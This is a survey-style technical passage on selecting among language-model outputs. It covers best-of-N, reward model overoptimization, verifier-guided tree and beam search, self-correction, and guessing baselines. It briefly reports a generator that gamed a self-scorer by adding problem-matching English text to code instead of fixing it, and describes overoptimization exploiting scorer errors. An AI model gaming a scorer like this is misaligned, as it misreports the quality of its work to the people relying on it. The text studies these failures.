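This is reward overoptimization, in which selecting harder for a high score eventually selects for the scorer's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N can overoptimize only if the scorer's ROC curve is not concave. The curve here is not concave because the strictest threshold accepts only wrong answers, so it starts flat along the bottom before it rises.

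Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) studied the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more quality ratings than people could supply, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" scorer. It labelled answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then selected the best of N answers with a proxy and graded the choice with the gold scorer. The proxy's score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose more slowly and could then fall. For best-of-N, they fitted the gold score's change with

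R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the returned answers from the model's usual output. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement as d grows. Quality peaks when d = α/(2β).

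The damage grows very slowly with N because d does. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in gold score is 0.83 with 10 samples, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and is still 0.81 with 10,000. An experiment that stops at 100 samples can easily miss such a gradual fall.

The gold scorer was itself a model, so the experiment measured how far two models' scores diverge under selection. An answer that both models scored too highly counted as an improvement. The formula describes average scores in that experiment and does not guarantee correctness on a particular task.

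*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem theoretically for a reward model that is accurate on average over the generator's ordinary answers. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was before selection. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is e, its average error on the answers that best-of-N returns can therefore grow in proportion to e√N. A larger N makes the pool more likely to contain a good answer but also increases this possible error, so the best guarantee comes from a limited N that depends on the quality of the reward model.

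A remedy called inference-time pessimism limits how strongly a high score can favor an answer. It subtracts a cutoff from every score, discards answers whose scores fall below zero, and randomly picks one of the rest. Each remaining answer's chance of being picked is proportional to its reduced score multiplied by how often the generator produces it.

In the example above, a cutoff of 0.5 gives correct answers a total weight of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020 and overrated ones 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the method would return a correct answer 80% of the time. A larger pool would only bring the rate closer to 80%, whereas best-of-N with 1,000 samples would almost always return a wrong answer. The frequency filter in Best-of-Majority also guards against choosing overrated answers.

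Huang, Block and colleagues prove that their method's guarantee doesn't deteriorate as N grows. The method still needs a suitable setting for how far to trust the reward model, which determines the cutoff. In the example, a cutoff above 0.9 would leave only the overrated answers. The method also cannot help much when the wrong answer that the scorer rates highest is common, since it gives common answers more weight.

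### Errors shared by solver and checker

Many systems use a language model to check another model's work or its own. If the solver and checker misinterpret a problem in the same way, the checker will approve the solver's mistake. Adding more checkers may not help, because they can make the same error.

Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers. The table compares one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such verdicts.

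| MATH-500 answers | One verdict | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |

Voting strengthens whichever verdict most judges already give. It raises precision only if it improves the ratio t/f. Here it increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by 2.6%, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers got past most of the judges, voting over nine verdicts reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

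Improving a verifier can be a better use of computation than running it more often. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B as verifiers on MATH, one given only a prompt with two examples and the other also trained on checks written by GPT-4o. The trained version matched the other's results with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation, and its best results were higher.

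He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, deliberately created a shared error by adding one false sentence to programming problems, such as one saying that an input list is always sorted. They left the official hidden tests unchanged. A control version added a true but irrelevant sentence. Five models from before 2025 wrote 64 programs per problem on HumanEval+, MBPP (another set of short tasks) or LiveCodeBench, though not every model ran on every benchmark. A model that saw the same problem statement then wrote tests, and the system returned the program that passed the most of them.

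Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did well on HumanEval+, but adding a false sentence lowered its accuracy by 13.8 points. A lower ceiling on accuracy accounted for 6.5 of those points, and selection errors for the other 7.3.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+ | Original problem | With false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, 64 programs | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Correct program available but not selected | 4.7% | 12.0% |
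| Accuracy after selection | 85.8% | 72.0% |

This was the largest fall in accuracy among the 11 combinations of model and benchmark. Across all 11, accuracy after selection fell by 8.4 points, and selection errors accounted for 4.3 of those points. Accuracy fell and selection errors rose in every combination, although the rise in selection errors was statistically significant on its own in only four.

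On the original HumanEval+ problems, 40.6% of the lists in the 32-billion-parameter model's tests were unsorted. The share fell to 21.8% with the false sentence and was 41.8% with the irrelevant one. The false sentence therefore made the tests less likely to catch a program that works only on sorted lists.

He and colleagues then kept the candidate programs fixed and removed the false sentence only from the prompt for writing tests. Selection errors fell by between 2.9 and 7.9 points, depending on which of three models wrote the tests. Since the programs were the same, the improvement must have come from the tests. When the false sentence stayed in the prompt, writing 30 tests instead of 5 made no difference on HumanEval+ and reduced selection errors by only 2.6 points on MBPP.

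A separate review of each program's robustness, which did not rely on the false sentence in the problem statement, worked better than extra tests from the misled model. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval+, the review added up to 5.4 points to accuracy, or about 42% of the gap to the oracle, while the extra tests added 1.0 point. He and colleagues inserted the errors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often real problem statements contain them. The result is still a reason to keep the solver's assumptions out of the checker's prompt where possible.

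Model-written tests can also fail in the opposite direction, as Hu's did when they rejected every program in most pools.

### Varying the verifier's strength

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) compared seven verifiers on the same problems. They used recent LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but in fewer than 70% of them. Four artificial verifiers rejected 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. The other three used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, and both sets combined, with the combined set serving as the oracle.

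Each method submitted eight programs per problem. The verifier discarded some, and the score was the precision in the formula above, the share of the remaining programs that were correct. This measure is demanding. If 20% of programs are correct and the verifier accepts all of them, rejecting half of the wrong programs raises the precision only to 33%, and rejecting three-quarters raises it to 50%.

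Yoshiyama and colleagues tested three existing approaches:

- filtering samples from the unchanged model,
- voting among programs that produce the same outputs, after the verifier has removed some,
- rewriting the model's instructions in response to the verifier's verdicts.

All three did worse as the verifier weakened. Drawing more samples for filtering helped mainly when the verifier was strong enough to reject wrong programs. When the verifier accepted everything, it gave no feedback for rewriting the instructions, so accuracy stayed at the original model's level.

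Their own method, test-time self-play, trains without a verifier for the target problem. One copy of the model writes related practice problems, each with a reference program whose outputs supply the correct answers. Another copy trains on those problems and then attempts the original one. The method's score barely changed across the seven verifiers and was the highest with each one. With no useful verifier, it improved accuracy by 35 percentage points.

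This is consistent with the ceiling on selection, because training changes the model and therefore the candidate pool. The method requires a separate training run for each target problem, so it suits only problems valuable enough to justify one.

Self-play's advantage depended on how often the original model was right. On problems the original model solved between 10% and 70% of the time, self-play helped a little with strong verifiers and a lot with weak ones. On problems it solved at most 10% of the time, self-play made almost no difference. With the strongest verifiers, self-play did slightly worse on these harder problems than filtering the original model's samples, which could still find a rare correct program.

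## Oracle scores inside tree search and repeated revision

A system can also use scores while it is still generating answers. It can write several versions of a first step, keep the highest-scoring one and continue from there. It can also finish an answer, score it and use the score to decide whether to revise it. Each score affects everything the system generates afterwards.

### Why scoring errors compound

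Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. A complete sample is correct once in 1,024 attempts, so a pool of five has a coverage of 0.5%. If the system instead writes five versions of each step and keeps one before moving on, it generates about the same amount of text, but at least one version of each step is right 97% of the time.

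| How often the scorer picks a right version when there is one | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 52% (random choice) | 0.1% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 99% | 66% |
| 100% (oracle) | 73% |

The step-by-step oracle's 73% is far above 0.5%, the most any selector can reach on five complete samples. The proof for fixed pools still holds, because the step-by-step oracle helped create a different pool. In best-of-N, a scorer that picks a correct candidate 90% of the time loses a tenth of the oracle's successes. In the table's step-by-step search, the same error rate at every step loses about two-thirds of them.

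He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse this advantage for a beam search that ranks unfinished answers by the model's own probabilities. Their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the length of the answer, while guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially many. They assume that the beginning of the best answer is always more probable, by a fixed margin per token, than any other beginning of the same length. They also construct a case where this assumption fails and a beam of one discards the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. Beam search never returns to a discarded beginning, so accurate scores later on can't recover the best answer.

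The oracle in the ten-step example scores unfinished solutions by whether they are on track. Most experiments have only the correct final answer to check against, so they can't score an unfinished solution directly. A common workaround is to have the model complete each unfinished solution several times and score the completions. If a sound first step leads to the correct answer in 10% of completions and the system tries five, all five fail 59% of the time. A perfect final-answer oracle then gives that step a zero, the same score as a dead end, which leaves the search no basis for choosing between them. A scorer that happened to rate the sound step higher would do better, so guiding a search with an oracle doesn't necessarily produce the best result it could achieve.

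### Three ways to use the same scorer

In their 2024 study *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of the scorer and the way a system used it. The generator was CodeLlama-13B. It wrote database queries for 400 questions from Spider and 300 from Bird, another text-to-SQL benchmark, and Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. They compared three methods:

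- Re-ranking samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score, which is best-of-N with N = 5.
- Iterative correction asks the generator to fix the best program so far, for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score exceeds 0.99 or hasn't improved for three rounds.
- Tree search builds a program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It takes the highest-scoring unfinished program, samples possible next steps, and has the generator complete each one. A step's score is the highest score among its completions.

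The experiments used the correct answer to simulate scorers with controlled accuracy. Each simulated scorer computes the true score s, between 0 and 1, then reports s with probability τ and 1 − s with probability 1 − τ. In mathematics, s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In text-to-SQL, s measures how much the first five rows of the query's result overlap with those of the reference query.

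When true scores are all 0 or 1, τ is also the scorer's pairwise accuracy if ties count as half. Given one correct and one wrong program, the scorer reports both scores truthfully with probability τ² and inverts exactly one, producing a tie, with probability 2τ(1 − τ). Its pairwise accuracy is therefore τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ.

Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. On text-to-SQL, all three methods needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat greedy generation, which writes a single program from the model's most probable tokens. Tree search was the worst method at 0.8 and below, but at 0.9 it improved sharply and began to beat the other two. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until τ reached 1. Chen and colleagues concluded that the more elaborate methods are worth using only if the scorer is at least 90% accurate.

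The way tree search scores a step helps explain this threshold. If all five completions of a dead-end step are wrong, a single inverted score gives the step a perfect 1. With independent errors, at least one of the five scores is inverted 67% of the time at τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9, but never at τ = 1. Re-ranking scores only five programs per problem, so there are far fewer chances for such an error.

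The simulation inverts scores at random, but a real scorer may repeatedly favor the same kind of mistake, so a real scorer with 90% pairwise accuracy could guide a search better or worse than the simulated one.

### The reversal on Spider

For deployable scorers, Chen and colleagues asked a language model whether each program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. With these scorers, none of the three methods at first beat greedy generation's 62.3% accuracy on Spider. Chen and colleagues also examined 50 pairs of Bird queries that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly. In 25 of them, the model had ranked a query that didn't run higher.

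They therefore gave a score of zero to any program that failed to run, and showed the model the results of those that did. Together, these changes raised a fine-tuned CodeLlama scorer's pairwise accuracy on Spider from 69.7% to 88.5%. The next table compares the oracle with this scorer on the two SQL benchmarks, and with a similarly improved GPT-3.5 scorer on GSM8K.

| Benchmark and scorer | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
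|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, oracle | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Spider, deployable | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Bird, oracle | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| Bird, deployable | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, oracle | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% (100 problems) |
| GSM8K, deployable | 47.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% (100 problems) |

Tree search solved 21 more Spider questions than re-ranking with the oracle, but 11 fewer with the deployable scorer. Replacing the oracle with the deployable scorer reduced the number of questions solved, out of 400, by 35 for tree search and by 3 for re-ranking. A developer choosing a method from the oracle results would have picked tree search, which was the least accurate of the three methods with the deployable scorer.

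Chen and colleagues compared the methods using McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. With the oracle, both elaborate methods beat re-ranking on Spider by a statistically significant margin. With deployable scorers, neither did so on any benchmark. Tree search with these scorers did worse than re-ranking on Spider, but the difference could be due to chance. The study's counts imply that re-ranking solved 28 questions that tree search missed, and tree search solved 17 that re-ranking missed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time. The evidence that tree search lost its advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became worse than re-ranking.

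On GSM8K, accuracy with tree search fell from 73% to 51% when the deployable scorer replaced the oracle. Because tree search was slow, Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems, so the tree search figures aren't directly comparable with the others in the table. On those 100 problems, they found no significant difference between tree search and re-ranking, even with the oracle.

On Bird, the oracle sometimes failed to guide tree search. Iterative correction with the oracle solved 25 questions that oracle-guided tree search missed. In 12 of these, tree search had the right unfinished query but chose another with the same score. Such ties can occur early in the search, when every step still scores zero. Tree search solved 15 questions that iterative correction missed, so the difference between the methods may be due to chance (p = 0.15).

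### Overwritten answers and longer running times

Chen and colleagues also examined the questions that re-ranking solved but the other methods missed with the deployable scorers in the table. On Spider, iterative correction missed 37 such questions. In 29 of these, the scorer ranked a wrong query above a correct one, and in 15 of those, the system had found a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one. Tree search missed 28, 17 of them because of scoring errors. When the beginning of a query was wrong but scored highly, the search tended to keep extending it. In the other 11, the search stopped before finding a correct query. A longer search might find correct queries for some of these, but it would also produce more wrong queries that the scorer could overrate.

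Revision can also exploit a scorer's weaknesses. When CodeLlama-13B scored its own revisions on GSM8K without the execution check, accuracy fell to 10.2%, from 39.4% with greedy generation. The generator often copied the program and added an English explanation instead of fixing the code. The explanation tended to share words with the problem, which raised the score, but the output could no longer run as a program. With the improved scorer, accuracy rose to 42.2%.

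In the oracle simulations, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking or iterative correction, mainly because it kept completing unfinished programs to score them. With the deployable scorer on Bird, re-ranking averaged 16 seconds per question, iterative correction 85 and tree search 266. In the time one tree search took, re-ranking could have sampled and scored many more than five programs. Tree search had no clear lead in accuracy to justify the extra time.

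A better scorer saved tree search nearly two minutes per question on Bird by discarding broken programs early. The same scorer slowed iterative correction, because a poor scorer often gives a wrong program a very high score and so ends the revision too soon. In the Spider simulation, raising τ from 0.6 to 1 increased the average number of rounds from 1.3 to 1.7.

### Using the answer key to decide when to stop

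Iterative correction could overwrite a correct query because the system could not detect when to stop. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues measured how much an answer key helps in deciding when to stop. They had a model answer a question, then review and revise its answer for up to two rounds. In one version, they checked each answer against the key and stopped once it was correct, while in the other the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

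| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, stopped by the answer key | Two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

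CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy rose in all six cases with the answer key and fell in all six without it.

The key only prevented the model from revising a correct answer, so accuracy could not fall. A run with the key stops at the first correct answer, so it succeeds whenever at least one of the three answers (the original and two revisions) is correct. If the prompts are otherwise the same, its expected accuracy is therefore the upper limit for any method that chooses among those three answers.

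In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues showed that improvement under this rule is weak evidence that a model can correct itself. They replaced the revisions on CommonSenseQA with random guesses among the options not yet tried, and still stopped when the answer was right. Each question has five options, so two guesses raise the expected accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 82.0% to 91.0% for GPT-4, and four guesses would raise it to 100% for both. With two guesses, random guessing almost matched GPT-3.5's own revisions and beat GPT-4's.

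Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA than on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues suggest that wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a request to review the answer can push the model towards another option. They also tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

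Revision also uses extra model calls, which a system could use for a majority vote instead. In a related experiment on GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers for two rounds. After nine responses in total, they were right 83.0% of the time, while a majority vote over nine independent responses was right 88.2% of the time. All these models date from 2023, and newer ones may judge their own answers better. A test of that would still have to let the system decide when to stop, because using the answer key to decide can make even random revisions look useful.

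### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) separated errors made during search from errors in the final choice. They guided a beam search with deployable scorers and measured the coverage of the finished paths, so any loss compared with plain sampling came from the search.

Yu and colleagues used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. As scorers, they tested an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the correct answer, and a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. At each step, the search considered eight candidates for every path it kept. The researchers compared the finished paths with an equal number of independent samples.

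With one finished path, guided search using the process reward model scored more than 20 points higher than plain sampling on GSM8K. By 16 paths it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. With the outcome value model on MATH, guided search fell behind at 4 paths and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The losses were larger on hard problems, as the table shows for DeepSeekMath on three of the five MATH difficulty levels.

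| Coverage of guided search minus coverage of plain sampling | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 path | +11.6 points | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 paths | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 path | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 paths | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison favors guided search because it generated roughly eight times as much text for each finished path. A fairer test of its lead at one path would compare it with the best of eight plain samples, chosen by a scorer of similar quality. At 32 paths, guided search trailed plain sampling despite the extra text. A system that must return a single answer might lose less by using guided search than these figures suggest, because it would need a deployable scorer to find the additional correct answers among the 32 plain samples.

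To find out where the searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the model complete each unfinished solution 4 or 16 times, depending on the benchmark. They counted an unfinished solution as viable if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by the outcome value model, the scorer discarded every viable solution available at some step. The labels are imperfect, since a flawed solution can reach the right answer by luck, but most failures seem to come from the scorer rather than the generator.

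Yu and colleagues improved the search by relying less on the scorer. Instead of always keeping the highest-scoring partial solutions, they picked at random, giving better odds to those with higher scores. This raised the chance of keeping a viable solution at a given step by 1.6 to 11.8 points. They also tried completing each partial solution once and scoring the finished version, which improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. They measured both improvements at individual steps, not in the accuracy of final answers.

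### Beam search with newer scoring methods

Widening a beam carries the same risk of overrated candidates as enlarging a best-of-N pool. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse this with a simple model. One of n candidates is correct, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and each score has random noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives their estimate of the largest useful pool:

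n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. Small improvements in a scorer could therefore allow a much wider search.

The formula is better treated as a warning than as the point where search becomes harmful. In this model, the highest-scoring candidate is more likely to be correct than a random one whenever Δ is positive, even in a very large pool. Selection does worse than a random pick only when the scorer makes systematic errors, as in reward overoptimization.

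Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scoring each solution by the generator's own confidence made no difference for Qwen at width 4 and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. Scoring with a process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. The comparison was with a single sample, so it doesn't show whether guided search would have beaten a vote or best-of-N with the same computation.

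In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and logic, using Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B as the generator. They scored unfinished solutions either by whether each step was correct or by the estimated chance of reaching the right answer.

| Method | Average of five benchmarks | MATH | ScienceQA | Tokens generated |
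|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 47.9% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 587 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 56.2% | 76.5% | 63.4% | 14,778 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 59.4% | 80.5% | 67.0% | 14,791 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 46.0% | 77.4% | 44.8% | 19,837 |
| Same search, with a vote at the end | 57.0% | 78.4% | 62.1% | 19,911 |
| Beam search, future success | 58.7% | 80.1% | 64.8% | 12,337 |
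| Same search, with a vote at the end | 60.7% | 79.0% | 66.6% | 12,639 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 63.1% | 81.1% | 70.3% | 15,179 |

Beam search guided by step correctness generated more than 30 times as much text as a single sample and was less accurate on average. It helped on MATH, whose problems were used to train the scorer, but did badly on other subjects. A step can be correct without making progress, for example by restating the problem, so a search that rewards correct steps may keep choosing ones that don't advance the solution. Scoring steps by their estimated chance of future success avoids some of this.

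Much of the lost accuracy came from using the scorer to choose the final answer. When Fadeeva and colleagues took a vote among the five finished paths instead of returning the highest-scoring one, average accuracy with step-correctness scores rose by 11 points, with almost no change in the amount of generated text.

Their own method, verifier-guided self-consistency, uses both kinds of score but doesn't always keep the best-scoring step. It proposes one step at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends on its scores. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently this way, then takes a majority vote. Its 3.7-point lead over weighted voting suggests that step scores can help when the search uses them cautiously. But the scorers were larger than the generator, and Fadeeva and colleagues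 estimate that the method took about 6.5 times as much computation as a plain vote over 25 samples.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) also reports that guided search beat sampling complete answers. On MATH, with a budget of 64 scorer calls, beam search was right 51.8% of the time and best-of-N 42.4%. A majority vote over 64 samples was right 44.6% of the time. Guided search can therefore do better even with deployable scorers, at least on mathematics and at that budget.

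### Whether tree search now pays

Unlike beam search, tree search can return to an earlier step, but it may spend most of its budget on the many possible beginnings of a solution. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of unfinished solutions at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can no longer add to it or to any earlier depth, so it has to move forward. It can still backtrack, but only to solutions at the deepest full depth or beyond.

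They compared this method with best-of-N and with Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods Chen and colleagues had used. Llama-3.1-8B used a trained reward model, while the two Qwen3 models scored their own unfinished solutions by answering a yes-or-no question, much as the scorers in the 2024 study had scored programs. Each row averages four benchmarks, and the brackets give the amount of text generated relative to best-of-N.

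| Generator | Best-of-N | Monte Carlo tree search | Width-limited tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 56.1% (4.3 times) | 62.4% (1.4 times) |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7% | 35.0% (2.8 times) | 38.4% (0.8 times) |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 41.2% (3.2 times) | 45.7% (0.8 times) |

These results change part of the 2024 conclusion. Tree search with deployable scorers is more accurate on average than best-of-N, even when a model judges its own work. The conclusion about compute still largely holds for ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which gained only 2 to 4 points while generating about three to four times as much text. Width-limited search gained 7 to 8 points and, with the Qwen3 models, generated less text than best-of-N.

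The real saving is probably smaller, because Xu and colleagues count only the generator's tokens. Tree search also has to score every step, while best-of-N can score each finished answer once. Their main comparison also omits majority voting, which was a strong competitor with 25 samples in Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments. The generators in both studies had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

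A developer can't judge from pairwise accuracy alone whether a scorer is ready for tree search. GPT-3.5 with execution results reached a pairwise accuracy of 90.0% on Chen and colleagues' Spider pairs, but tree search with that scorer was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pairwise accuracy of 78.3% for a newer scorer on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. The newer scorer isn't necessarily worse, since the tasks are different and may be harder to judge. To choose between tree search and re-ranking, a developer has to run both with the intended scorer and the same total budget, including scoring.

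## Guessable answers and faulty tests that raise the ceiling

An oracle ranker grades a model's answer without checking the reasoning behind it. If a model guesses option C and C is correct, the oracle counts the problem as solved, even if a perfect judge of reasoning would reject every candidate in the pool. Mistakes in the answer key or the tests can also raise or lower the ceiling.

### How far guessing gets

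A random guess on a four-option question is wrong 75% of the time, so eight independent guesses are all wrong about 10% of the time (0.75^8). Eight guesses therefore give about 90% coverage with no knowledge of the subject. Guessing without repeating an option gives 100% coverage in four guesses.

GPT-OSS-20B's five-sample ceiling on GPQA-Diamond is 86.0%, only about 10 points above the 76% that five random guesses would reach. The model's majority vote did far better than random guessing, but the ceiling is weak evidence of how much more the model knew. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of models that train on problems they generate, leaves pure multiple-choice tasks out of its coverage results for this reason.

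Open-ended questions are safer only when there are far fewer samples than plausible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses cover 6% of problems, 1,000 cover 63%, and 10,000 cover more than 99.9%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems, where the answers to one set of probability problems take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage on that set with 8,192 samples per problem, but guessing at random among the 30 values would reach 99% with 136.

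One response is to limit k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 samples because larger pools give flawed reasoning more chances to produce the right answer by luck. Dragoi and colleagues instead propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. Averaged over five OMEGA tasks, the untrained model's score fell from 14.9% at τ = 0.2 to 1.1% at τ = 0.8. Over the same range, the score of the best model trained with reinforcement learning fell only from 33.6% to 23.3%.

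The threshold has to be above the success rate of random guessing. A random guesser is right on 25% of attempts at a four-option question, so with enough samples it would pass a threshold of 0.2 on every question. Cover@τ also isn't a ceiling on what selection can achieve. If a model produces a correct proof once in 50 attempts, a good verifier could find that proof, but a threshold of 0.2 would count the problem as unsolved.

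### A list of common answers as a baseline

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how much of a model's coverage a simple list of guesses could match. They used the 128 MATH problems from Brown and colleagues' study and compared three ways of producing k answers:

- drawing k samples from the model,
- taking the k most common answers in the MATH training set, which gives the same list for every problem,
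- drawing ten samples from the model and filling the remaining places from the top of the list.

The list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0 and does not depend on the question. The table gives coverage at k = 1,000.

| Source of the 1,000 answers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 model samples | 94% | 97% |
| 10 model samples and 990 guesses | 87% | 91% |
| 1,000 guesses | 73% | 73% |

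To separate the model's contribution from what guessing would achieve, Yona and colleagues rescale the result:

normalised coverage = (model's coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

For the 70B model, this is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.24/0.27, or 0.89. For the 8B model, it is 0.78. A score of 1 means the model covers every problem, 0 means it does no better than the list, and a negative score means it does worse.

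Most MATH answers are small whole numbers, so counting upwards from 1 covered about as many problems as the list did in the first hundred guesses. The list pulled ahead only when it began to include common fractions and negative numbers, so its success doesn't depend on knowledge of the training set.

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either produces the right answer within a few samples or does little better than guessing. The 8B model's results fit this well at k = 100, where ten samples and 90 guesses matched the 83% coverage of 100 samples. The 70B model's results fit it less well at k = 1,000, where replacing 990 samples with guesses lowered coverage by six points, or about eight of the 128 problems. The list of guesses also has an advantage because its entries are all different, while a model often repeats answers.

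The 73% means that a coverage figure of 73% would be no evidence of reasoning, not that the models guessed on 73% of the problems. A high ceiling made of guesses would also be useless to a scorer, because a list of 1,000 bare numbers contains no working to judge. The scorer would have to solve the problem itself to pick the right number.

The weakest models, including all eight Pythia models, did worse than the list. The list reaches 73% coverage on MATH with 1,000 guesses, while Pythia-160M reached 57% with 10,000 samples, a result that had looked like evidence of hidden ability. The model's normalised coverage at 1,000 samples can therefore be no higher than −0.59.

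Guessing can even beat much stronger models on factual questions. Yona and colleagues tested two Gemini and two Gemma 2 models on 128 items from EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as the position a footballer plays. For large enough k, the k most common training answers for each question type included the correct answer for more items than any of the four models did. Guessing beat Gemini-Flash on question types with few distinct answers in the training data (as few as 52) and lost to it on types with many (up to 9,608).

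### Whether correct answers have sound reasoning behind them

Coverage below the guessing baseline suggests that a model is reaching correct answers by luck. To check, Yona and colleagues read ten solutions with correct final answers by Pythia-12B, the best of the models below the baseline. Nine had faulty reasoning. In one of the nine, two cyclists set out towards each other from 13 miles apart, and the model had to find how far one of them rode. It wrote 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and was marked correct because the answer is 5 miles.

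Brown and colleagues had made a similar check and found the opposite. They read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that matched the GSM8K answer key, and the reasoning was sound in 96 of them (91%).

| How often the model was right on the problem | Problems | Solutions read | Soundly reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 |

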